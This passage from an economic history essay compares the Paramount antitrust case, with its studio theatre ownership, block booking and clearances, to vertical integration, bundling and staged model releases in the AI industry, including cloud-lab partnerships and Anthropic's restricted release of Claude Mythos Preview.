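According to the foreclosure theory behind the case, the studios' control of the best theatres kept outside producers from earning enough to make good films, and their control of good films kept outside theatres from becoming first-run houses. Hanssen objects that this is circular, but the two kinds of control could reinforce each other, as when a rich team buys the best players and so stays rich. The main difficulty is showing that outsiders would have done better without that control.

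By 1948 the claim that the studios shut out independent producers had largely dropped out of the case. Monopoly in production was no longer at issue, and the U.S. Supreme Court said the central problem was which theatres got the profitable first runs. It noted that the public could still see every film on a later run. The decision therefore mainly concerns input foreclosure, the denial of films to independent theatres. The justices hardly examined the exclusion of independent producers, which is the relevant question for anyone citing the decision as a precedent for protecting independent AI developers.

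The evidence of harm to theatres was substantial. The majors gave large chains privileges that small independent theatres did not get, such as unlimited playing time, more freedom to reject films and lower rentals for double bills. A chain could also negotiate for all its theatres together, so a distributor that refused its terms in a competitive city risked losing access to towns where the chain owned the only theatre.

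The justices nevertheless declined to make vertical integration illegal in itself. Integration was illegal if a company undertook it to control a market and suppress competition, or if it gave the company the power to exclude competitors and the company intended to use that power. The justices sent the question of the theatres back to the trial court, which had blamed the majors' licensing practices rather than their ownership of theatres.

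The trial court then changed its mind, and Hand (1949), in *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc*, concluded that the theatre holdings had played "a vital part" in the violations. The majors fixed minimum ticket prices in their licences, and a major that owned theatres in a town had its own reason to stop nearby independents from cutting prices. The arrangement worked only if all the distributors kept to it, since one that let theatres charge less would have drawn customers away from the others' theatres. Hand also found very little competition among the majors. On this view, theatre ownership mattered because it gave five supposed competitors a common interest, even though none owned enough theatres for a monopoly.

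### Bookings at 23 Warner theatres

If the majors used their theatres to shut out rivals, Warner's theatres should have shown mostly Warner films. Hanssen tested this with booking sheets from 23 Warner-owned theatres in Wisconsin for the 1937–38 season. The sheets cover 1,950 first-run screenings of 347 films. Warner films took only 16 percent of showing days, the same share as Paramount's and Fox's and less than MGM's 18 percent.

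The movie palaces, huge city-centre theatres that played the most expensive productions before general release, did show only their owner's films. They were about 5 percent of the Big Five's theatres but brought in perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the chains' revenue. Ordinary theatres needed other studios' films because no studio made enough. The average run in the Wisconsin sample was 3.4 days and double bills were normal, so a theatre that showed only new films would have needed about 215 a year. Warner released around 42 a year in the early 1940s.

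Hanssen thinks studios owned theatres partly because nobody could tell how popular a film would be until it opened. Suppose a Warner theatre has booked an RKO film for at least three days and hardly anybody comes on the first day. Replacing it with a Fox film would bring in more money overall, but RKO would lose rental and might object. If RKO owns theatres too, it has less reason to object, because it gains when its own theatres drop other studios' unpopular films early. Columbia owned no theatres, so it would lose rental when its films were dropped and gain nothing in return.

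The booking sheets support this explanation. The Wisconsin theatres ended 16 percent of Big Five screenings before the agreed minimum, compared with 6 percent for the Little Three. After allowing for factors such as a film's expected popularity, Hanssen still found a gap of seven to ten percentage points. Theatres were supposed to pay a penalty for stopping early, but they did so so often that the studios probably did not collect it. In one group of bookings, replacing a film after its first day raised the theatre's takings by 17 percent of an average day's revenue, and the penalty would have turned that gain into a loss of 6 percent.

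This is good evidence that theatre ownership had a use other than exclusion. But it comes from a single chain in Wisconsin, and the Big Five differed from the Little Three in more than their theatres. Being able to change a film's run more easily also seems a small reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on theatres.

### Could the Big Five favour one another and still exclude outsiders?

Conant describes a different pattern, in which each of the Big Five gave the other four's theatres first runs of its films. Most of them concentrated their theatres in different parts of the country, so Warner needed Paramount's theatres in some regions and Paramount needed Warner's in others. This arrangement would fill Warner theatres with MGM and Paramount films. The Wisconsin figures are therefore evidence against Warner having shut out MGM, but they don't show whether the two studios together shut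 out everyone else.

The same data give the reply some support. Big Five films made up about three-quarters of the 1,950 screenings and Little Three films made up the rest, so no other distributor had any. Yet the eight majors released only 71 percent of American features between 1937 and 1946. The theatres needed hundreds of cheap films to fill out their double bills, and they evidently got all of them from the majors.

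The explanation may be innocent. Most outsiders made low-budget films, and a first-run theatre may simply have preferred a major's low-budget film to Monogram's. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to compare outsiders' films with majors' films of similar quality and cost, and we can't make that comparison from the booking sheets.

The Little Three appear to have been harmed much less than Conant suggests. Their films made up about a quarter of the screenings in Warner's theatres and, in 1939, earned about 21 percent of the national box office. Hanssen also points out that independents owned more than a quarter of first-run theatres, so an outsider could approach independent first-run theatres in many cities, though not in the 38 where the Big Five or their partners had all the first-run theatres.

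Lawsuits provide a little further evidence. Conant would have expected many suits for damages from independent producers, but found only two that reached a reported decision after trial. Goldwyn won his case against Fox's theatres. Eagle-Lion accused the Loew's and RKO chains of keeping most of its films out of the better neighbourhood theatres in New York between 1946 and 1951, but lost on appeal by two votes to one. The courts had already found in the Paramount case that the two chains divided the majors' films between them in New York, but the judges in the majority did not think this proved that the chains also refused to compete for independent films.

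The Big Five would have found it hard to keep excluding independent producers without some agreement. Suppose that turning down a good independent film costs a theatre chain $100,000, and that keeping the producer small is worth $60,000 to each of the five, or $300,000 in total. A chain acting alone would book the film, because refusing it would lose more than the chain gains. If all five refuse and share the cost, each loses $20,000 and gains $60,000. The majors were capable of such coordination, since the courts found that they coordinated on ticket prices and the order of runs. It remains uncertain whether they also coordinated against outside producers, though there is much better evidence that they disadvantaged independent theatres.

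### When integration lowers prices

Integration can also benefit customers by removing a second markup. Suppose that at a ticket price P, the number of tickets sold is Q, with

P = 10 − Q

and that neither making nor showing the film costs anything extra per ticket. An integrated studio maximises Q(10 − Q). It sells 5 tickets at a price of 5 and earns 25.

If a separate distributor charges the theatre w for each ticket sold, the theatre maximises Q(10 − Q − w), so it sells (10 − w)/2 tickets. The distributor knows this and sets w to maximise w(10 − w)/2, which gives w = 5. The theatre then sells 2.5 tickets at 7.5 each. The distributor earns 12.5 and the theatre 6.25, a total of 18.75.

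| | One integrated seller | Separate distributor and theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket price | 5 | 7.5 |
| Tickets sold | 5 | 2.5 |
| Total profit | 25 | 18.75 |

When a supplier and the company it sells to each add a markup without counting the sales that the other loses, customers pay more and the two companies earn less in total than if they were merged. Economists call this double marginalisation.

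In *Does Vertical Integration Decrease Prices?*, Gil (2015) tested whether vertical integration lowered cinema ticket prices, using prices and revenues for 393 theatres in 26 cities that the trade paper *Variety* printed between 1945 and 1955. Integrated theatres charged less and sold more tickets than independent ones, and prices rose faster after the studios gave up their theatres than before. Gil considers this consistent with double marginalisation.

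The mechanism is less certain. The example assumes a fee per ticket, but theatres paid either a flat rental or a percentage of their takings. A flat rental does not change the most profitable ticket price, and a percentage changes it only a little. If serving each customer costs the theatre 1 and the distributor takes 40 percent, the theatre charges about 5.83, compared with 5.50 for an integrated company. Hanssen doubts that double marginalisation was a major motive, because the studios' ordinary theatres mostly showed other studios' films. The minimum ticket prices in the majors' licences also fit the theory poorly, because a distributor worried about theatres' markups would have wanted a maximum.

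Gil's price results are still the best evidence that integration did film audiences some good. The end of minimum prices should, if anything, have pushed prices down, yet they rose faster. Other changes in the same decade, especially the arrival of television, may also have affected prices. Lower prices would not rule out foreclosure either, since cheap tickets at a Warner theatre would not have helped a producer who could not get a film into it.

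Double marginalisation may be a bigger problem in AI than it was in film, because developers charge outside app makers for every token. The maker of an independent coding tool pays the API price for its model and adds its own margin. A frontier developer that sells its own coding tool only has to cover the cost of inference, so it can charge less. This is good for programmers but hurts the independent company, even if the developer treats everyone fairly.

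### Cloud companies and the labs they finance

Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe a competitive AI industry as one with several rivals at each layer and no firm active at more than one. This standard is much stricter than the rule in the Paramount case. Google does not meet it, because the company designs chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and sells office software. Stucke and Ezrachi worry that large technology companies will extend their power from one layer to the next, and argue that it is far easier to keep a market open than to reopen it later.

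Most cloud companies have entered model development through investment. Microsoft has committed about $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019. In return, OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and to let Microsoft use its technology in Microsoft products. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic by March 2024. Anthropic named Amazon its primary cloud provider, and Amazon began offering Claude to its cloud customers.

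In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies, published a report on these two partnerships and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had various rights to revenue, consultation and exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. They were concerned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other companies to get computing capacity, and that cloud companies might learn sensitive information about developers that compete with them. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

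The spending commitments give cloud companies an advantage over other investors. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab that must spend half of it on the company's servers, and that providing this $2 billion of computing costs the company $1.2 billion. The company makes $800 million on the computing, so its investment costs it $3.2 billion on balance, while a pension fund would pay the full $4 billion for the same stake. This helps explain why cloud companies became the labs' main backers, and it would be true whether or not they hoped to shut anyone out.

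Barnett sees the partnerships as an efficient division of labour between companies that have money and data centres and companies that are good at building models. Training a frontier model was so expensive and risky that venture capitalists might not have funded it, and OpenAI might never have become a serious competitor without Microsoft. Critics therefore have to show how OpenAI could have raised the money some other way. Barnett also points out that Microsoft has backed other model developers, including Mistral and Inflection, and that OpenAI has offered businesses ChatGPT at prices that undercut Microsoft's own AI products.

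The partnership has also become less exclusive. OpenAI at first had to use Microsoft's Azure. In January 2025 Microsoft settled for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and in October it gave that up. By then OpenAI was also buying capacity from Oracle, Google and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company with which it had an $11.9 billion contract. Before 1916 Adolph Zukor depended on Paramount and had no comparable way to spread his films among four distributors.

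This is strong evidence against the claim that Microsoft had locked up OpenAI, but Barnett makes the relationship sound freer than it was. According to the companies' announcement, the October 2025 agreement kept Azure as the only cloud through which customers could buy OpenAI's API, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A business that used Amazon's cloud could still buy from OpenAI directly, but Amazon could not resell the API, so Azure's competitors were partly shut out. These terms may not last, since the two companies had already revised their agreement once that year.

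The disagreement is clearest over developers that lost their independence. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and senior staff in March 2024, and Google did the same with the chatbot company Character.AI that August. Press estimates put the deals at more than $1 billion and about $2.5 billion respectively. Barnett thinks they may show how hard it is for a small developer to survive without a rich partner. A sceptic would answer that Microsoft and Google each absorbed a possible competitor. Both can be right, and we cannot tell from the deals alone whether either developer would have survived on its own.

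### Who gets the chips

A non-exclusive contract is of limited use if there is no capacity to buy. When chips are scarce, a cloud company that also sells AI products has to choose between using them for its own products and renting them to customers.

In January 2026 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that Microsoft gave new chips first to its own products, such as Copilot, and to its research, and that Azure customers got what remained. She said Azure's growth would have passed 40 percent if cloud customers had received all the chips that had recently come online.

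A company that sends chips where it expects to earn the most would behave this way even if it had no interest in harming rivals. But the effect on an outside lab is the same as mild input foreclosure, and regulators could not easily tell the two apart. The effect is greatest on newcomers, because they lack the large labs' long-term contracts.

Warner's theatres had to show other studios' films because Warner could not make 215 a year. A cloud company, by contrast, can fill its data centres with its own work by training larger models, giving its assistants more time to reason or offering them to more people. The Big Five's need for other studios' films kept their theatres partly open, but cloud companies' weaker need for outside work gives outside labs less protection. These labs have to rely on cloud companies competing for their business. There is a good deal of such competition. In November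 2025 even Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, agreed to invest in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity.

### Labs that compete with their customers

*The Inference Bottleneck* sets out when a developer would gain by giving competing apps a worse service. The developer does not have to raise its price. It can answer rivals' requests more slowly, let them send less text at a time or hold back some features, all of which outsiders would find hard to prove. Its own app then looks better and wins some of their customers. But some rivals will leave, and the developer will lose the fees they paid. In the model, the developer discriminates if

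α × m × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

On the left, α is how much an app's quality depends on the model, m is the developer's margin on each customer of its own app, s_U is that app's market share and s is the share of each rival. On the right, p is what a rival pays for access, ρ is the probability that it enters the market and q is the quality of service it gets. The most important term for a market with several developers is η, which measures how readily rivals leave when service gets worse.

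An example with invented numbers shows how the developer's choice depends on η. If α is 0.5, m is $100, s_U is 0.3 and s is 0.1, the left side is 12. If p is $20 and ρ and q are both 0.8, the right side is 20 times η. When η is 0.4, the developer stands to gain 12 and lose 8 by discriminating against its rivals, so it does. When η is 1, it stands to gain 12 but lose 20, so it treats them equally.

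If apps can easily switch between models, η is high and the apps are fairly safe from foreclosure. *The Inference Bottleneck* predicts a greater risk where a product is built around features specific to one model. It applies the formula to four companies and finds that conditions favour foreclosure most at Google and OpenAI. It rates Anthropic's risk as low in consumer apps but higher in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools that run on Anthropic's API. These ratings rest partly on judgement because nobody has measured most of the formula's terms. They are not evidence that any company has discriminated. In a companion paper, Besanson and Celani nevertheless argue for rules requiring neutral treatment.

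In at least two well-documented cases, a lab has cut off a competitor. In June 2025 Windsurf, a coding-tool company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, said that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that computing capacity was short. Two months later *Wired* reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI had broken terms that bar customers from using Claude to build competing products, but that it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons.

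The Windsurf case comes closer to the foreclosure that regulators worry about, because Windsurf was an app company that competed with Claude Code. It shows that a lab can cut off an input quickly and will sometimes do so when a customer is about to join a rival. It is weaker evidence of lasting power, because Windsurf could still offer Google's and OpenAI's models, and its users could connect their own Claude accounts. Barnett would also ask whether programmers ended up with worse or more expensive tools, and there is little sign that they did.

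### Default places on devices

A company can also shut rivals out of an outlet by paying for the best place on a phone or computer. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default search engine on iPhones. In September 2025 the judge in the government's case against Google barred it from making exclusive distribution contracts for search and for its Gemini app, but let it keep paying for placement. The government had also asked that Google give notice of any investment in an AI company, a request Barnett criticises as going well beyond ordinary merger rules.

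OpenAI has also bought or negotiated placement on other companies' devices. In June 2024, it agreed with Apple to make ChatGPT available within the iPhone's own software. The deal was not exclusive, so Apple could add other assistants.

Early evidence suggests that being the default helps a chatbot less than it helps a search engine. Barnett cites figures from the web-traffic company StatCounter for the American chatbot market in December 2025. ChatGPT had about 75 percent, Microsoft's Copilot 9.4 percent and Google's Gemini almost 6 percent, even though Microsoft controls Windows and Google controls Android. The true gap is likely smaller, because StatCounter counts the visits that chatbots send to websites and so probably misses many questions people ask Copilot inside Word or Gemini on a phone.

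Phone owners also have more choice than first-run theatre audiences did. Someone in Atlanta in 1940 who wanted to see a new film had to go wherever it was playing, while an iPhone user can install another chatbot in a minute. Being the default is an advantage because many people never switch, but buying that position can be very expensive. A payment as large as Google's to Apple would equal about a quarter of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of October 2026.

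## Bundled sales and staged release

A studio could influence what a theatre showed without owning the theatre. It could make the theatre rent weaker films along with popular ones, and it could decide how many weeks the theatre waited for each film after city-centre theatres had shown it. The majors did both to thousands of independent theatres.

### Renting films in blocks, unseen

The trial court in the Paramount case defined block booking as licensing one film, or group of films, on condition that the theatre also takes others from the same distributor. Blind bidding, which the court called blind selling, means licensing a film before the theatre owner can see it. The two usually went together because studios sold a season's films before making them, so a theatre owner had only the title, the plot and the actors' names to judge a film by.

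Paramount introduced bundled sales in the late 1910s. A theatre that wanted Mary Pickford's films had to take between 13 and 104 titles, and the largest block was enough for two new films a week all year. In the 1940s Universal still offered its whole line as one package of about 50 features, plus westerns, serials, shorts and newsreels.

The terms were often less strict than this suggests. Some contracts let a theatre cancel a certain number of films. Under a 1940 settlement with the government, the Big Five agreed to screen films for theatre owners before licensing them and to put no more than five in a block. Few owners attended the screenings. United Artists rented every film separately, and its contracts forbade it to use one producer's film to sell another's. Its producers were independent, so a producer with a successful film had no reason to help sell another's unsuccessful one.

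The U.S. Supreme Court objected that block booking enlarged the monopoly that copyright gives a film's owner. If a theatre has to take a bad film to get a good one, the bad film earns money from the good one's appeal. Other distributors also lose the chance to compete for that screening date with a better film. The justices objected only to a refusal to license one film unless the theatre took another, not to licensing films in blocks.

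### Stigler's two theatres

The economist George Stigler argued in 1963 that a distributor gains nothing by forcing a worthless film on a theatre. A theatre that would pay $8,000 for one film and nothing for another will pay at most $8,000 for both, and the distributor could charge that for the first film alone. Stigler thought distributors gained from bundling because theatres differed in what they would pay.

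| | Film X | Film Y | Both films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that theatre A will pay | $8,000 | $2,500 | $10,500 |
| Most that theatre B will pay | $7,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| Highest price that both accept | $7,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Distributor's income from both theatres | $14,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |

The films bring in $19,000 sold separately and $20,000 sold as a block, because the differences in what the theatres will pay for each film partly offset each other when the films are sold together. Selling them as a block raises revenue only if the theatre that values X more values Y less. If we swap the two values for Y, the theatres will pay $11,000 and $9,500 for the pair, and the distributor earns $19,000 either way.

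The example also assumes that the distributor charges every theatre the same price. *Does Economics Provide a Reliable Guide to Regulating Commodity Bundling by Firms?* (Kobayashi, 2005) describes evidence against this from a 1983 study by Roy Kenney and Benjamin Klein. They examined the later case that Stigler had written about, in which films were sold in blocks to television stations. Prices varied from city to city, and in cities with several stations, the distributor Loew's auctioned the films. If Stigler were right, Loew's should have insisted on blocks mainly in cities with one station, where it could not hold an auction. In fact, it broke up blocks more often in those cities.

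Stigler's argument also leaves out the theatre's limited number of play dates. Suppose a theatre has agreed to pay $200 for a film that will take in $300, and an outsider then offers one for the same dates that will take in $400. Without the earlier commitment, the theatre could pay the outsider up to $300 and still earn as much as it would from the first film. But because it owes the $200 whichever film it shows, it will pay the outsider no more than $100. A distributor that fills the calendar early can therefore keep out a better film, even if it earns no more from its own weak one.

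*Bundling and Competition for Slots* (Jeon and Menicucci, 2007) is more favourable to bundling. It models two suppliers with several products each and a buyer with room for only some of them. A supplier that sells products individually has to give the buyer a better deal on all of them to place one more, so it may hold back a good product. With bundles, the buyer always ends up with the best selection, because a supplier gains nothing by including a product the buyer will not use. But the model assumes that everyone knows what each product is worth, so it doesn't cover a theatre owner who signs for a season of films that haven't been made yet.

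### Did blocks save money?

Kenney and Klein thought block booking in theatres was mainly meant to prevent what they called oversearching. Suppose a theatre agrees to take ten films at $100 each, their average value. By the time the films arrive, results elsewhere show that five are worth $150 and five are worth $50. If the theatre can reject the $50 films, it pays $500 for the other five and the distributor loses half its income. The distributor would then have to price every film separately, and both sides would spend time and money estimating values only to divide the same $1,000.

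*The Block Booking of Films Reexamined* (Hanssen, 2000) found little support for this. Block booking began when oversearching was not a problem, distributors applied it flexibly, and theatres often did not use their contractual rights to reject films. Hanssen accepted the producers' explanation that theatres needed many films and blocks were a cheap way to supply them. *How Block Booking Facilitated Self-Enforcing Film Contracts* (Kenney and Klein, 2000) replied that contracts were deliberately stricter than the terms the parties expected in practice, and that a distributor that cared about its reputation could relax them later. This explains the flexibility but makes the theory harder to test, since both strict and lenient treatment would fit it.

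Selling films to small theatres was expensive. *Harvard Business Reports* (1930) quotes an industry witness who told a congressional hearing that a salesman's trip to a theatre 50 miles away would cost more than the rental. More than 5,000 of the country's 20,303 theatres were in towns of 2,500 people or fewer, and some films rented for $7.50 to $12.50.

Avoiding the cost of separate visits is a good reason to offer blocks but a weaker reason to refuse to sell single films. If a separate visit cost $15, the distributor could add $15 to the price of a film sold alone and let the theatre choose. Oversearching explains the refusal better, because the distributor would be trying to stop theatres from picking out the good films. The desire to keep rivals out of theatres' schedules also explains it.

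Evidence from video rental shops favours the efficiency argument. *Analyzing the Welfare Impacts of Full-line Forcing Contracts* (Ho, Ho and Mortimer, 2011) studied agreements that required a shop to take a distributor's full line of films. The agreements increased market coverage and efficiency, and gave distributors little leverage over one another. These findings may not apply to theatres, because a theatre that books one film for Saturday night has to turn down the others, while a video shop can stock many titles at once.

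The best available test of how block booking affected theatres is what they showed after the courts banned it. Gil's *The Impact of Bundling on Product Variety* examines the same theatres as the study of ticket prices. Theatres that the majors had owned began to show more films from other studios, but independent theatres did not change. If block booking had forced independents to show films they didn't want, we would expect them to have changed too. The shift at the majors' former theatres therefore looks more like an effect of separate ownership. Gil also found that the number of films per theatre rose after 1949 and suggests that the ban may have increased efficiency. Falling attendance could also explain the rise, by shortening runs.

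### From downtown to the neighbourhood theatre

A run was a film's showing at one stage of its release in an area, and the clearance was the protected interval before the next run could begin. A zone was the area in which a given clearance applied. The timetable below is an invented example of how runs, clearances and zones worked together in one city.

| Run | Theatre | Ticket | Days on which it shows the film | Clearance before the next run |
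|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Downtown palace | 60 cents | 1–14 | 42 days |
| Second | Large neighbourhood theatre | 30 cents | 57–63 | 21 days |
| Third | Small neighbourhood theatre | 15 cents | 85–87 | None |

Someone who lives next to the third theatre can see the film for 15 cents by waiting twelve weeks, or pay 60 cents to see it downtown now. The trial court found that distributors set the price differences to draw as many people as possible to the early runs. Suppose 10,000 people in the city will see the film. If 4,000 go to the first run and 3,000 to each of the two later runs, they spend $3,750. If 6,000 go to the first run and 2,000 to each of the later runs, they spend $4,500 on the same number of tickets, which is 20 percent more.

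The court accepted that some delay was necessary because theatres had to share a limited number of prints. Clearance added another wait after a print became available. The court thought this reasonable if it protected a theatre from nearby competition and did not last too long or cover too wide an area.

The majors applied a fixed scale that often ignored these limits. Some theatres had clearance over others that did not compete with them. Some contracts gave an exhibitor's future theatres clearance over everything nearby, so an independent with a better theatre could still have to wait behind one that had not yet been built. The majors asked the U.S. Supreme Court to let them also consider what clearance they needed for a fair return on their films. The Court refused, because companies that owned theatres could have used that argument to hold back independents.

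### Subscriptions that include the model

Anthropic sells monthly plans for its coding tool, Claude Code, that include a certain amount of model use. Stancil notes in *This is why we can't have nice things* that the same use would cost far more through the API. The plans therefore bundle the tool, which has many competitors, with a model, which has few.

*An Economic Perspective* (Singer, 2016) describes a tie as a bundle in which the stand-alone price of the main product is infinite. The plan is neither a tie by this definition nor block booking, because anyone can buy the model through the API without Claude Code. But a high enough stand-alone price can have much the same effect. Suppose a plan costs $200 a month and includes use that would cost $1,000 through the API. A rival toolmaker that pays the full API price has to charge at least $1,000 for the same use to cover its costs, even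 if it charges nothing for its tool.

Whether this is a discount or a penalty depends on what the API would cost without the plan. Raising the API price to push programmers into the plan would be a penalty, but recent prices fell. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide. Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40 two months later. These prices are no sign of a penalty, though the API might have been cheaper still without the plans.

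Customers also seem to want this bundle. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tried to take Fable, its best model, out of the flat-rate plans and charge for it by the token. Subscribers protested, some began to look at OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic changed its mind. Theatre owners, by contrast, complained that they had to take the whole block.

Stigler's argument leaves out production costs, which matter for AI because of inference. The economists William Adams and Janet Yellen added them, as Kobayashi explains. In one of their examples, the first product costs $30 to supply and the second $20. One customer values the first product at $55 and the second at $45. The other three value them at $40 and $60, $10 and $90, and $90 and $10.

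| How the seller offers the products | Prices | Seller's profit | Total gain to seller and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only separately | $90 and $60 | $140 | $170 |
| Only as a bundle | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Either way | $90 each, or $100 for both | $230 | $230 |

When only the bundle is for sale, two customers each receive a product they value at $10 but that costs $20 or $30 to supply. This is wasteful, but the bundle still does more good than separate sales because other customers get products they would otherwise go without. Selling the products both separately and as a bundle avoids the waste. Flat-rate AI plans can create a similar problem, since subscribers who have already paid may use the model for tasks worth less than the computing they require. Usage limits reduce this waste but don't eliminate it.

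Subscribers can inspect what they are buying much better than theatre owners could, because they can try a plan for a month and cancel. They know less about what the plan will include later, as the dispute over Fable showed. Stancil also wonders whether anyone would notice if Anthropic quietly answered Fable requests with the cheaper Kimi. A programmer who waits a month before subscribing loses only that month's use of the tool, and smaller customers don't have to wait behind larger ones.

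### Cloud credits and enterprise packages

Large customers often buy AI under multi-year contracts. Narayanan and Kapur list these among the methods that labs are borrowing from enterprise software, along with discounts for promising to spend a certain amount and prepaid credits that the customer can spend with only one supplier.

These contracts can shut out a rival in the same way as a block of films that fills a theatre's calendar. Suppose a company has promised to spend $10 million with one lab this year and has used only $6 million by September. Another lab then offers an equally good model at half the price. The company owes the first lab the remaining $4 million either way, so its next $4 million of use there is effectively free, and the second lab can't win that business even at half price.

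The closest film precedent is the franchise, a contract for all of a distributor's films over more than one season. The trial court found franchises unreasonable because they lasted too long and covered every film, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to rule them illegal in every case. They could help a small theatre as well as exclude competitors. A long AI contract can likewise give a customer a lower price and guaranteed capacity. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that such contracts will hold customers for long, because experienced corporate buyers will insist on being able to leave and antitrust regulators can easily see what the contracts do.

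Office packages come closer to block booking. If a company needs Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace and cannot buy it without the built-in assistant, it has to buy both. If it can buy a cheaper version without the assistant, it has a choice that many theatre owners did not have. Either way, it can pay for a second assistant and use both, whereas a theatre with one screen could show only one film at a time.

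The clearest conditional sale in AI occurs when a cloud company invests in a lab and requires it to spend much of the money on the company's servers. This is not blind bidding, because the lab can inspect a data centre before it signs, though it may be committing to chips that do not exist yet. Similarly, a business that signs a three-year contract for a lab's models can test the current model thoroughly, but it is mostly buying models the lab has yet to train.

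A customer who signs one of these contracts just before a better model appears elsewhere may have to pay twice or wait until the contract ends. Delaying keeps the customer free to switch, but others may reserve the capacity first.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding security flaws in important software. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited the release because it thought the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. The programmer Simon Willison supported the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

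| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model or a successor |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 initial Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations |
| 9 June | The public could use Fable 5, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards |
| 1 September | The public could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted organisations |

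The public therefore waited 63 days for a model of this class and then got a more restricted version. According to mythos.one, Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In film runs, by contrast, the neighbourhood theatre eventually showed the same film as the downtown movie palace.

According to WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic gave partners the model to find and fix flaws in their own basic systems, not for general product development. This restriction made access less useful as a commercial favour. There is no sign that partners had to buy another Anthropic product to get access.

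The trial court said that a theatre's connection with a distributor should not affect its clearance, and the choice of launch partners raises a similar concern. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all partners, and all three have invested in Anthropic or agreed to. They also run much of the world's software, so any serious list would have included them. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also partners. If they learned something from the model that they could use in their products, smaller competitors may have been at a disadvantage.

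Downtown audiences paid extra to see a film in its first run, and the pricing of Mythos Preview looks only partly similar. Its reported price, which Anthropic has not confirmed, was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5.1. But Anthropic backed the Glasswing programme with $100 million in usage credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the reported price, so many partners may have paid little or nothing.

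Outsiders could read about the model before they could try it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, and that this was its first for a model it was not selling. A model card is far more informative than the outline of an unmade film, but outsiders could not check this one by running their own tests.

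### What a delay costs

Delayed access can be a greater disadvantage in AI than in film because users can build on a model. By the time a neighbourhood theatre got a film, many of its customers had already seen it downtown, but the downtown theatre had not used the film to make a better one. A company with early access to a model can use it to write software, find flaws or improve its own products, and it keeps the results when everyone else gets access.

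The size of this advantage depends on whether it lasts. If a model makes a team of programmers 20 percent more productive, the team does about 12.6 extra days' work in 63 days of exclusive use. Most competitors could survive that lead, but it matters much more if the team launches first and signs customers to long contracts, or if it uses the model to build the next one. The greatest risk is therefore to companies in the same business as the early users, especially other AI developers.

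For many other users, a delay does less harm than it did in film. A film loses much of its value as people see it and the publicity fades, but a model works just as well for late customers as for early ones. Late customers may even get a better version for less money, as those who waited for Fable 5.2 did. A small accounting firm that gets a new model two months late loses two months of better help, but the early users have not used up the demand for its services.

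In security, a delayed release can benefit the people who wait. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). When a partner repairs a widely used browser or operating system, people without access to the model are safer too. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as the partners. Organisations that write their own software get less protection, because nobody else will repair it for them.

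Open-weight developers limit how long either kind of head start can last. On general benchmarks, downloadable models match a publicly released model after about three months, and in cybersecurity they take longer. Once they match it, the first developer can no longer decide who may use that level of ability. Customers who had to wait gain access, but so do attackers, which means defenders have only until then to find and repair the flaws.

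## Private rules and government permission as conditions of release

In April 2026, Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. Two months later, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users' access to two newer models, and Anthropic ended up withdrawing both models for all users. The film industry was also subject to both its own rules and government censorship, and it wrote those rules largely to avoid the censorship.

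Gatekeeping is the power to decide what reaches the public. A gatekeeper's reasons may be commercial, as when it turns down a film because few people would pay to see it, protective, as when it holds something back because it might hurt people, or political, as when it wants to help or punish a party, a company or a point of view. One decision can have all three kinds of reason, and the protective one is usually the easiest to defend in public.

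### How Hollywood came to censor itself

Chicago began licensing films in 1907, and in 1913 Ohio set up a state board that had to approve every film shown there. The distributor Mutual Film sued and lost. In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled that film exhibition was "a business, pure and simple" and that guarantees of free speech did not protect it. The ruling left other states free to copy Ohio, and in 1921 legislators in 37 states introduced almost a hundred censorship bills. Each new board could order its own cuts and delay a release, so a national distributor might need several versions of the same film.

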